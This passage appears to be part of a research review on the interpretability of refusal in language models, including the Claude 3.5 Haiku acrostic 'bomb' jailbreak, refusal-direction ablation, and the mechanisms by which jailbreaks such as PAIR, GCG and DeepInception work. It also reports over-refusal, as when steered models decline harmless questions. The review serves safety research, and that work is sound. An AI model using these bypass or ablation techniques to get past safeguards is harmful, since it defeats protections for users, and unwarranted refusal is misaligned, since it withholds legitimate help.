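*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering along any of them raised the refusal rate by a similar amount. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds reduced refusals broadly across the categories. These results partly support the single-direction account, because the directions share a large component that strongly affects whether the model refuses. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

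Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the effect on wording more directly in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which asks for the developer's hidden instructions. The model refused both, but it described harmful requests as dangerous or illegal and used phrases like "as a language model" when refusing questions about itself.

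The researchers then added the direction for harmful requests while the model was responding to questions about itself. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced between 1.13 and 2.16 per 100 tokens. In another experiment on harmless questions, they activated features associated with harmful requests, and the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

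In Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means overlapped heavily with a direction that separates harmful requests from neutral ones (cosine similarity 0.68) and slightly with one for questions about the model (0.24). A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the single direction is a mixture of components for different categories. They fitted each category's direction to only ten prompts per group, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so the exact angles are weak evidence. The change in wording is better supported, because it appeared in all ten test prompts and, more weakly, in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

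Their work also shows that the measured refusal rate depends on how refusal is defined. When they ablated features associated with questions about the model, the refusal rate, measured by counting refusal phrases, fell from 100% to 35%. But according to a language model acting as judge, most of the change was from outright refusals to evasive answers, and the model disclosed little more than before.

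The single-direction account explains unnecessary refusals less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that the model's representations of harmful requests it refused were well separated from those of benign requests it answered. The benign requests it wrongly refused, however, overlapped with the ones it answered. A request can therefore score low on the refusal direction and still be refused.

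### Recognising harm and refusing

The prompts used to find the refusal direction differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could represent either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by including harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

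Zhao and colleagues examined the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because chat software adds a few special tokens to mark the end of the user's turn, and they had noticed that refusal depends heavily on those tokens. At each position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused.

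At the end of the request, the model's activity on harmful requests that it went on to answer was closer to its activity on other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, it was closer to the activity on harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activity first reflected whether the request was harmful, and then whether the model was about to refuse.

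This gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone could not show that the two do different things.

The researchers needed a task where the two directions would push the answer opposite ways. They told the model that a user wanted to do something, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a user who wants to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", as though the model now represented cake-making as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

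One reader of the team's online post objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal in this task. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name. They think the direction makes words with a refusing sense more likely, and that whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer is an open question. If the direction favours "No", the unchanged "No" in the cake example is weak evidence of how the model represents the request. The opposite case is more useful, where the user wants to make a bomb and the model normally answers "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No", but a direction that made the request seem more harmful should have made "Certainly" more likely.

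Other studies have since found the same separation. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can represent a translated request as harmful without the signal being strong enough to trigger a refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that tries to link the harmfulness and refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' refusals changed but their internal representation of harmfulness hardly did. The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

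### From particular harms to a "harmful request"

If models represent particular harms separately but refuse all harmful requests in much the same way, those representations should converge somewhere in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their main example is the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". The model will write an advertisement for either substance alone. It refuses to write one for both because mixing them creates chloramine, a toxic gas. None of the words in the request is alarming by itself, so a list of forbidden words would not be enough to identify the danger. The model has to combine "bleach" and "ammonia" with a fact about chemistry.

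Claude 3.5 Haiku learned during fine-tuning to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers drew the attribution graph for the word "I". Choosing that word is a reasonable stand-in for the initial decision to refuse. The graph does not explain why a model continues a refusal, or why it sometimes stops halfway through an answer.

A graph for one prompt cannot show whether the same features matter for other prompts, but the cross-layer transcoder's learned weights can be used to estimate how strongly any two features tend to interact across many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed these weights backwards to features for specific harms and categories of harm, and forwards to refusal features in later layers.

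They then drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused, and strongly connected to one another. Two types stood out among them, the first of which responded to particular dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in computer security, and was active mostly in text resembling pretraining data. These features excited those of the second type, which responded to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation between a person and an assistant.

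Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. This would explain how a model can learn to refuse a wide range of requests from a fairly small amount of safety training, since it would already have most of the necessary concepts. On this hypothesis, safety training could also leave gaps, because a harm that fine-tuning failed to connect to these features would not lead to a refusal, even if the model had learned about it in pretraining.

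The connections between the two types of feature come from the transcoder's weights, but the researchers inferred the order in which the model learned the features. They based this on finding very few refusal features in feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. This is fairly weak evidence, because ordinary web text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, and a dictionary trained on it could easily miss refusal features that the model has.

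Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself is a better test. This is possible with OLMo, an open model whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training. The exploratory study *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted harmfulness directions from different checkpoints and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger one. So the model had some usable representation of harm before refusal training, and later training either strengthened that representation or connected it more firmly to behaviour. The result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show that fine-tuning connected individual features to behaviour.

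Claude's features are also evidence against a single refusal direction. The influential features wrote to the residual stream in directions that fell loosely into several groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than one yes-or-no classifier, and note that it is consistent with the cones.

### Finding features by their effect on refusal

Lindsey and colleagues could give readable names to the features they found. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, had much less success with this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which may have a lot to do with how they chose their features.

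One study used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to look for, in each of 861 harmful prompts, a small set of features whose removal would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Without considering what the features meant, the researchers started with those that aligned with the refusal direction and discarded any that barely affected the probability of the word "I", which in these models too is a good indicator of a coming refusal.

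Ablating the features that remained produced a harmful answer for 70% of the prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers from Llama and five from Gemma, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Even allowing for the different autoencoders, refusal seems to be spread across many more features in Gemma.

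Of these features, 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts in question. Prakash and colleagues repeated the ablations on only the active features, and the success rate fell to about 43% in Llama and 12% in Gemma, although removing an inactive feature should change nothing. They attribute the drop to backup features. When the features that normally lead to a refusal are suppressed, the backups become active and partly replace them. To check this in Llama, they ablated only the active features, and 74% of the inactive ones they examined became active.

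Backups of this kind are a problem for circuit tracing because attribution graphs omit inactive features. A graph could correctly show how the model refused a prompt and still fail to predict what happens when someone suppresses some of the features in it. Redundancy may also explain why ablating several of Wollschläger and colleagues' directions at once had a larger effect than ablating one, although nobody has matched those directions to particular backup features.

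According to descriptions on Neuronpedia, some of the features represented harm or violence, but most had to do with programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also assigned Llama's features to categories of harm, such as privacy violations, based on the prompts that activated them. Three people assigned categories by reading the features' descriptions and top examples, and their majority choice matched these prompt-based categories in only 13.42% of cases.

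This need not contradict the account of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Neuronpedia descriptions come from a language model that looked at examples of general text, and a feature that responds to punctuation there could have a more specific role in a conversation. Sparse autoencoders are also unstable. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two of them trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. But people would also expect to find a tidy chain from "dangerous chemicals" to "harmful request" to "refuse", and Lindsey and colleagues selected and grouped their examples by hand. When researchers choose features purely by their effect, many of the features have no obvious meaning.

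One experiment brings the two accounts closer together. Prakash and colleagues switched on the dormant features in Gemma while asking it harmless questions. At lower strengths, Gemma described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At higher strengths, it refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same intervention produced garbled text with some extra uses of "no".

### Refusal in models that reason first

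The models discussed so far all start their reply immediately after reading the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, and then answer. This leaves more room for the decision to refuse to change, and the model reads its reasoning along with the prompt before answering.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested whether the refusal direction still works under these conditions. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they kept the model's original reasoning and steered it away from refusal only while it wrote the final answer, it complied with 39% of the requests. Using a direction taken from the end of the reasoning, instead of the end of the request, raised compliance only slightly, to 43%.

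When the researchers removed the original reasoning and steered the model in the same way, compliance rose to 70%, so that reasoning had evidently been reducing compliance. Compliance reached 94% when they let the model write new reasoning under steering. To test the effect of the new reasoning alone, they gave it to the model without steering, and the model complied with 48% of the requests.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the residual stream and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal. Text that the model has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse, as Qi and colleagues found with the opening words of a reply. An explanation of refusal in a reasoning model will therefore be incomplete if it covers only the activity at the end of the prompt.

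It is less clear what in the reasoning changes the answer. In the examples the researchers read, the original reasoning emphasised ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out. They did not check whether this held across all 100 requests or test whether deleting the objections would be enough to change the answer.

They also had to abandon the common method of measuring refusal by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". On 50 responses labelled by hand, this method recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a separate safety model recognised 84%. Studies that rely on phrase searches could therefore count differently worded refusals as compliance, particularly in reasoning models.

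The result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the other 2026 tests used models with 2 to 9 billion, so the challenges to the claim that a single direction controls refusal come from much smaller models than the largest in the original study. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on most commercial reasoning models, because the companies that sell them generally withhold both the weights and the unaltered chain of thought.

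## Why did one disguised request get past Claude 3.5 Haiku?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a dangerous request, its "harmful request" features usually become active before it starts to reply. But Lindsey and colleagues traced one prompt where those features stayed almost inactive until the model was already complying.

The prompt contains a nonsense phrase of four words whose initials spell "bomb". It tells the model to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spell, without first reasoning step by step. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "BOMB" and one sentence of instructions, then continued with "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions" and described such help as unethical. The researchers call the jailbreak partially effective. Because the reply contains both compliance and refusal, they could compare the model's activity before and after it began to refuse.

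The researchers drew separate attribution graphs for several points in the reply, along with one for an ordinary refusal.

### How the model refuses the plain question

To study an ordinary refusal, the researchers asked "How do I make a bomb?" and traced what led to the "I" that begins the model's answer. In the graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those request features, together with features that respond to human-assistant conversations, activate the "harmful request" and refusal features, and "I" becomes the likely next word.

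The important step is combining "make" and "bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer "How do I detect a bomb?", so mentioning a bomb isn't enough to make it refuse.

### How the model wrote "BOMB" without representing a bomb

The model's first output on the disguised prompt was "BOMB", but the graph for that token suggests that it wrote the word without first working out what the phrase spelled. Features for taking the first letters of words combined with each word of the phrase separately. The first word led to features that favour outputs beginning with B, the second to features that favour an O in the middle, and so on. These features all influenced the output directly, and the graph shows no point at which they combined into a representation of a bomb.

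Suppose, for example, that the features for an initial B add 2 points to the scores of BOMB, BOOK and BIRD. The features for O in second place add 2 to BOMB and BOOK, and the features for M in third place add 2 to BOMB alone. BOMB then has the highest score, with 6 points to BOOK's 4 and BIRD's 2, although no feature represents the whole word or its meaning.

The model's spelling mistakes fit this account, since they would be surprising if the model had been working from a single representation of the word. It almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produced something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". In the graph, the features for the final B did not make "BOMB" more likely, so the graph doesn't fully explain how the model usually got the last letter right.

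Showing that a concept is absent is harder than showing that it is present, because the transcoder might have no feature for it, or the concept might be hidden in an error node. The researchers looked for any harm-related features that were active before the reply began. Two were active at only about 2% of their level on the plain question. A third reached 30%, but it was less specific to refusal. Another was active on the words "make one". It was most active on examples about making weapons, and less active on examples about making other things. So the disguised request produced a little harm-related activity in the model, but far less than the plain question did.

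### Why the model did not refuse after writing the word

Once the model had written "BOMB", the word became part of its input, and it no longer had to assemble the letters. It still wrote "To make a bomb," next. According to the graphs, it produced these words mostly by copying from the prompt, following grammatical patterns and responding to the request for instructions. Some of the features involved normally help it write recipes. Features for explosives were active, but they did not feed into refusal.

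The graphs leave out inactive features, so they could not show why the refusal features had not activated. Lindsey and colleagues looked directly at the activity on the "BOMB" token and found two plausible candidates for features that signal a harmful request. These were active at about 30% and 10% of their maximum levels on the plain question.

The researchers hypothesized that the model had represented the bomb and the request for instructions but had not connected them. The request to make something was in the user's message, and the word "BOMB" was in the model's own reply. To connect them, the model's attention heads would have had to bring the request forward to the position of the new word. The "making a bomb" features became active only after the model had written "make" and "bomb" together.

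To test this, the researchers artificially activated one "making a bomb" feature on the "BOMB" token, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. The "harmful request" features rose from 3% to 70% of their level on the plain question. The probability that the model would continue with "I", the first word of a refusal, rose from almost zero to 85%.

The researchers also tried features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths including 50 times the normal level. The probability of "I" never went above 6%, but at the highest strength the model refused earlier than usual, after writing "To make a bomb,".

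The comparison is strong evidence that the missing connection mattered. An even larger increase in general "bomb" features had much less effect, so the size of the intervention cannot explain the result. But the experiment does not show why the attention heads failed to make the connection. The researchers inferred the reason from the timing of the features.

### Why the model finished the sentence

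By the end of "To make a bomb,", the missing connection had formed. Both "making a bomb" features that were active on the plain question had reached roughly 80% of their levels on that question. The model still didn't refuse at the comma, which suggests that representing a request as dangerous isn't enough to produce a refusal.

In the graph for the next word, features for refusing compete with features for giving instructions. The model was much more likely to give instructions, with only about a 5% chance of writing "I" and refusing from there. After one more word, it could still avoid giving useful information by keeping the sentence vague and then declining to be specific, which it did in about 30% of continuations.

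That chance largely disappeared once the model had named something specific. The researchers examined every plausible alternative for each of the next few tokens. Whichever they chose, the model was very likely to continue with the same kind of content until the end of the clause or sentence. At several of these points, the probability of continuing this way was above 99%.

In its plain-language account of the research, Anthropic attributes this to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Features that favour grammatical, consistent text help in almost every reply, but here they worked against a refusal. A sentence that has just begun a list cannot easily become "I cannot help with that" without a break.

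This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the missing connection. The probabilities show that the model rarely abandoned the sentence, but it could have continued for several reasons. The sentence could have ended sooner or continued with something harmless and still been grammatical. The model had probably learned from its training data what usually comes next in a sentence on this subject. The researchers mention self-consistency as well as grammar, and their measurements do not separate the two.

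The result also adds to Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not refuse at the start. In this case, at least, its tendency to refuse was still present and increased as the reply went on, but the model did not refuse until it had finished the sentence.

### Why the refusal came with a new sentence

When the sentence ended, the most likely next word was "However", at 59%, while "I" and "But" were each at 12%. In the graph for "However", "harmful request" features combine with features that respond to the start of a new sentence. The "harmful request" features receive input from the "making a bomb" features, which were responding to the model's own words. The model had in effect restated the disguised request in plain language, and the refusal depended on that restatement.

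Another group of refusal features in the graph made "However" less likely and an immediate "I" more likely, as in the refusal of the plain question. The graph suggests that the new-sentence features helped determine which of these two competing openings the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting the new-sentence features to zero. At first they kept the attention patterns fixed, as in the graph. The probability of "However" fell to 7%, that of "I" rose to 81%, and the model refused directly. As expected from the graph, removing the features changed the wording of the refusal but did not prevent it.

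They then repeated the experiment but let the attention patterns change in response. The model did not refuse. It continued with the instructions, giving "then" a 98% probability as the next word. The new-sentence features therefore affected refusal much more than the graph had shown, and they did so by changing where the model's attention heads attended.

An experiment can therefore confirm a graph that is misleading. Here, the intervention held attention fixed, and its results supported a graph that left out the main mechanism.

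The researchers also used their account to predict how sentence breaks affect the jailbreak, and their test confirmed the prediction. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families also tend to refuse only after a sentence has ended, so this behaviour is not unique to Claude.

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons for such failures, and each fits a different moment in this case. The disguise resembles mismatched generalisation, because the model could decode the initials but its refusal mechanism did not respond to a request in that form. The unfinished sentence resembles competing objectives, because the aim of producing coherent text conflicted with the aim of being safe. The graphs make both ideas more specific by suggesting which features failed to become active and when.

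### A comparison prompt that did not behave as expected

The researchers had planned to compare the acrostic with a weaker disguise. They wrote the word as separate letters, "B O M B", told the model to put them together, and asked how to make one. The model refused. They had expected it to refuse, but to come closer to complying than it did with the plain question. Comparing this prompt with the similar acrostic might then have shown exactly why the model refused one and complied with the other.

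Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe what happened instead in "Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The graph for this refusal showed a familiar sequence, in which the letters activated features for "bomb", these led to "harmful request" features, and those led to "I". But Chen and Lindsey could not find any features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had only a weak influence on one of the early "harmful request" features.

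This was a problem for their explanation of the acrostic. With the acrostic, the model had complied while "bomb" and "make" were unconnected and begun to refuse once they were connected. Here the words also seemed unconnected, yet the model refused immediately.

Based on the graph, Chen and Lindsey tested whether the word "make" mattered much to the model's answer. They replaced it with "detect", which made the question harmless. If "make" hardly mattered, the model should still refuse, and it did. It wrote "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons", although nobody had asked for such advice. It also refused the simpler question "How do I detect a B O M B?". When they hid the same harmless question in the acrostic, the model answered it helpfully.

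| Form of the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| Hidden in the acrostic | Begins to comply, then refuses | Answers |
| Spelled out in separate letters | Refuses | Refuses |

Chen and Lindsey confirmed with ordinary tests of the model's outputs that spelling out the word made it more likely to refuse than asking the question plainly. They had not noticed this before they saw the graph, because the model's replies to the two harmful requests had looked as they expected. They could have found the over-refusal without the graph by asking the right harmless question, but the graph gave them a reason to ask it.

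The graph did not explain the over-refusal. One "bomb" feature fed into several "harmful request" features, but it could not have caused the refusal by itself, because it was even more active on "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answers. When Chen and Lindsey set that feature aside and traced the "harmful request" features back further, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the separated letters resemble jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse during training. They looked for direct evidence of this, such as a feature for obscured text leading to the "harmful request" features, but found none.

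### Why the refusal named the wrong request

Chen and Lindsey had more success explaining why the model mentioned creating explosives when the user had asked about detecting them. They drew another graph for the word "creating". It showed that the main influences were the concept of a bomb from earlier in the text and a tendency to name something harmful that the model would refuse to do.

The researchers tested each influence by suppressing the features behind it. When they suppressed the features that favour saying "bomb", the model declined to give advice about "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". Claude does refuse requests for such advice, but the question had nothing to do with it. When they suppressed the refusal features, the model continued the sentence with "bomb detection", which described the question correctly but is not something the model normally refuses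 to discuss.

The results suggest that the opening words "I do not provide" led the model to finish a refusal, much as "To make a bomb," had led it to finish an instruction. The refusal then needed an object, and creating a bomb was a plausible choice. The interventions were strong, pushing the features well below zero, but each one changed the sentence in a way that fitted those features' role in the graph.

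The stated reason for a refusal can therefore differ from its actual cause. Someone who read only this reply would probably conclude that the model had misread "detect" as "make". According to the graph, the model began to refuse for some other reason and produced the description of the request afterwards.

Chen and Lindsey also found that feature labels can be misleading. Some features in the graphs looked specific to making bombs because their published text examples, which came from too narrow a set of texts, all had that in common. When Chen and Lindsey tested these features on more varied prompts, one was more active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on "How to make a bomb". It also responded to usernames and to the bomb emoji.

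This matters because the diagnosis of the acrostic depends on distinguishing "bomb" features from "making a bomb" features. Researchers relying only on the published examples could easily have put a feature in the wrong group. The distinction has better support here because the two kinds of feature had very different effects when the researchers activated them.

### What one case can establish

Connecting "make" with "bomb" can cause Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse, as the intervention on the "BOMB" token showed. But in the unsuccessful jailbreak, the spelled-out word led to a refusal without that connection. The missing connection therefore explains why the plain question and the acrostic had different results, but it can't be used to predict in general when the model will refuse a question about bombs.

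The published explanation also doesn't predict how much the choice of words in the acrostic matters. The researchers replaced the third word of the phrase with another word beginning with M, so the initials still spelled "bomb", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The model became very likely to refuse at the comma, where its chance of refusing had been only about 5%.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. They acknowledge that they chose cases where their tools had revealed something interesting, and that different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms. The acrostic is an existence proof that a production model can write a dangerous word before representing what it means, and that it can continue a harmful sentence after its "making a bomb" features have become active. One prompt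 is not enough to establish how often either happens.

The result also comes from a model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and that answered without a chain of thought. A reasoning model might spell out the hidden word and restate the request before answering, which could let it make the connection that Claude 3.5 Haiku made too late. This is a guess, and the case gives no direct evidence about reasoning models.

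In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to generalize beyond single cases. Their main experiment compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an even older model. Each pair consisted of a harmless request and an attempted jailbreak, and four of the jailbreaks succeeded. How much an attack changed the strongest paths through the graph predicted whether it would work, but the number of features it suppressed or introduced did not. The correlation for path changes was 0.46, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.72.

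The team then removed the three most important features from each successful attack, and all four attacks still worked. Wagle and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks depend on many pathways at once, but it could also mean that their method picked the wrong features. It is hard to tell which, because the two prompts in a pair often differed in subject as well as in whether they were an attack. One pair compared a request to explain photosynthesis with an instruction to ignore all training, so some differences between the graphs may have had nothing to do with jailbreaking.

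## Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model?

In the acrostic case, Claude 3.5 Haiku connected the request with the danger too late. Other jailbreaks use role-play, translation, code or strings of random-looking characters, and they may not exploit the same weakness. If they do, one defence might stop most of them; otherwise, developers will have to find and fix several weaknesses separately.

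Researchers disagree about whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model, and about what a successful jailbreak does. Some think it causes the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. Others think the model still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it. Both are possible in principle, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

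### Does the request look harmless to the model?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) argue that different classes of jailbreaks share a mechanism. They extracted a "jailbreak vector", a direction in the model's activations associated with one class of jailbreaks, and used it to make jailbreaks from other classes less effective, even when the prompts had little in common. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal of harmfulness, which they suggest could be the shared mechanism.

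The evidence that jailbreaks work mainly by weakening a model's harmfulness signal is fairly weak. In a 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues reported that the signal fell only slightly in one model, MPT 7B, and that the size of the fall did not track how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. If weakening the signal were the main reason jailbreaks work, the types that weakened it most should usually have succeeded most often. Ball and colleagues also described their evidence as correlational.

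The vector's effect on other classes of jailbreak is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because it comes from an intervention. But a push towards refusal could stop several jailbreaks even if they work in different ways.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) covers seven jailbreak strategies and five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. In Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from roughly the tenth layer onwards. The researchers then checked how the probes classified jailbreaks.

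Most of the jailbreaks looked safe in the early layers, but in the later layers of Llama-2-7B, the result depended on the strategy. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which wrap the request in another task or setting, looked safe up to the last layer. Prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, two methods that rewrite prompts automatically, looked harmful by the end. He and colleagues say that some successful attacks stay close to ordinary harmful requests in the model's activity, so even by this measure, a jailbreak can work without making the request look harmless in every layer.

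It is also doubtful that the probes measured harmfulness. They read the activity at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe gave words for agreeing ("Sure" and "certain") at one end and a word for refusing ("cannot") at the other. A "safe" reading on a successful jailbreak may therefore mean only that the model was about to answer, which is already clear from its reply.

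### Weaker refusal or stronger agreement

He and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that favour refusing or agreeing. They scored every attention head and MLP layer by its direct effect on the next word:

refusal score = (contribution to a refusing word) − (contribution to an agreeing word).

For Llama-2-7B, the two words were "Sorry" and "Sure". One attention head, the refusal head, contributed far more than the others to refusing harmful prompts. Another, the agreement head, contributed most to agreeing to safe ones. The researchers scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its average on ordinary requests, using harmful requests for the refusal head and safe ones for the agreement head.

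| Prompt given to Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The figures in He et al. show that some jailbreaks suppress refusal, some strengthen agreement, and some do both. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that every strategy does both. PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and made the agreement head almost as active as on a safe request. So did GCG, which automatically searches for strings to add to a request. GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head but barely affected the agreement head. DeepInception weakened the refusal head and strengthened the agreement head.

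The same strategy can also have different effects in different models. ReNeLLM almost completely suppressed the refusal head in Llama-2-13B, where the head scored 0.04, but left it at full strength in Vicuna-7B. If these heads matter as much as the researchers think, jailbreaks can shift a model from refusing to agreeing in several ways. However, the scores measure each head's direct contribution, not the effect of changing its activity.

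Across the five models, prompts that scored as safer on the probes also tended to shift the heads further towards agreement, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. He and colleagues treat this as a link between two levels of the mechanism. But they used the probes' directions to choose the words for the refusal score, so some of the correlation comes from how the score was constructed.

### Does the model still register the harm?

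In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) argue that jailbreaks leave much of the model's safety signal in place. They took the refusal direction from the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and worked backwards to estimate how much each earlier attention head contributed to it. They then compared the heads' activity on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those refused requests. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they got only 378 usable pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama-2, and 176 for Llama-3.

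Among the heads that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, 80 of 118 in Llama-3 and 43 of 82 in Llama-2 behaved much the same with or without the jailbreak. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, became less active under the jailbreaks. A slightly smaller group, mostly in the middle layers, became more active.

Yin and colleagues suppressed the weakened heads while the models processed harmful requests with no jailbreak. The attack success rate rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to make the models comply with most of the requests. The researchers note that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

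Their evidence that the model still registers harm is harder to interpret. The signal they call robust persists in successful jailbreaks, but it is weaker. In Llama-2, the average strength of the activity they measured in the middle layers fell 44%, from 0.397 on ordinary harmful requests to 0.222 on successful jailbreaks. In Llama-3, it fell 28%. The average also ignores whether each head's activity favours or opposes refusal, so it can't show that the remaining activity still favours refusal.

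The heads that became more active may be detecting the unusual wording of a jailbreak rather than harm. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the original harmful request from the effect of the text that the jailbreak had added. The weakened and strengthened heads responded to the request in much the same way, and the added text caused their responses to differ. If the strengthened heads are detecting unusual wording, they would help to catch jailbreaks, but their activity would not mean that the model recognised the request as harmful. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help to show whether these heads respond to the wording or to harm.

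A detector that the team built from a wider set of internal signals has the same ambiguity. On SALAD-Bench, one of the safety test sets, the detector scored 0.976 out of 1 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones with Gemma-2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. The model's activity contained information that its refusals did not reflect, but that information could have been about harm, the style of the attack, or both.

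The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement with *JailbreakScope*. The methods Yin and colleagues name include AutoDAN and PAIR. Prompts from these two looked safe in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and harmful in the later ones, which fits a pattern of weakened early heads and active middle ones. Yin and colleagues do not name any of the three strategies whose prompts looked safe in every layer. Some jailbreaks may hide a request's harmfulness from the model, while others leave it visible and prevent the refusal.

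### Does knowing one jailbreak help to predict another?

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a probe trained on some of them should predict whether others will succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on the models' activity at the last token of each prompt.

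When the training data included the attack methods being tested, the probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with over 80% accuracy for two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% for Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Only Ministral's results were consistently better. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without safety fine-tuning, so it may have had little refusal behaviour for the jailbreaks to get around.

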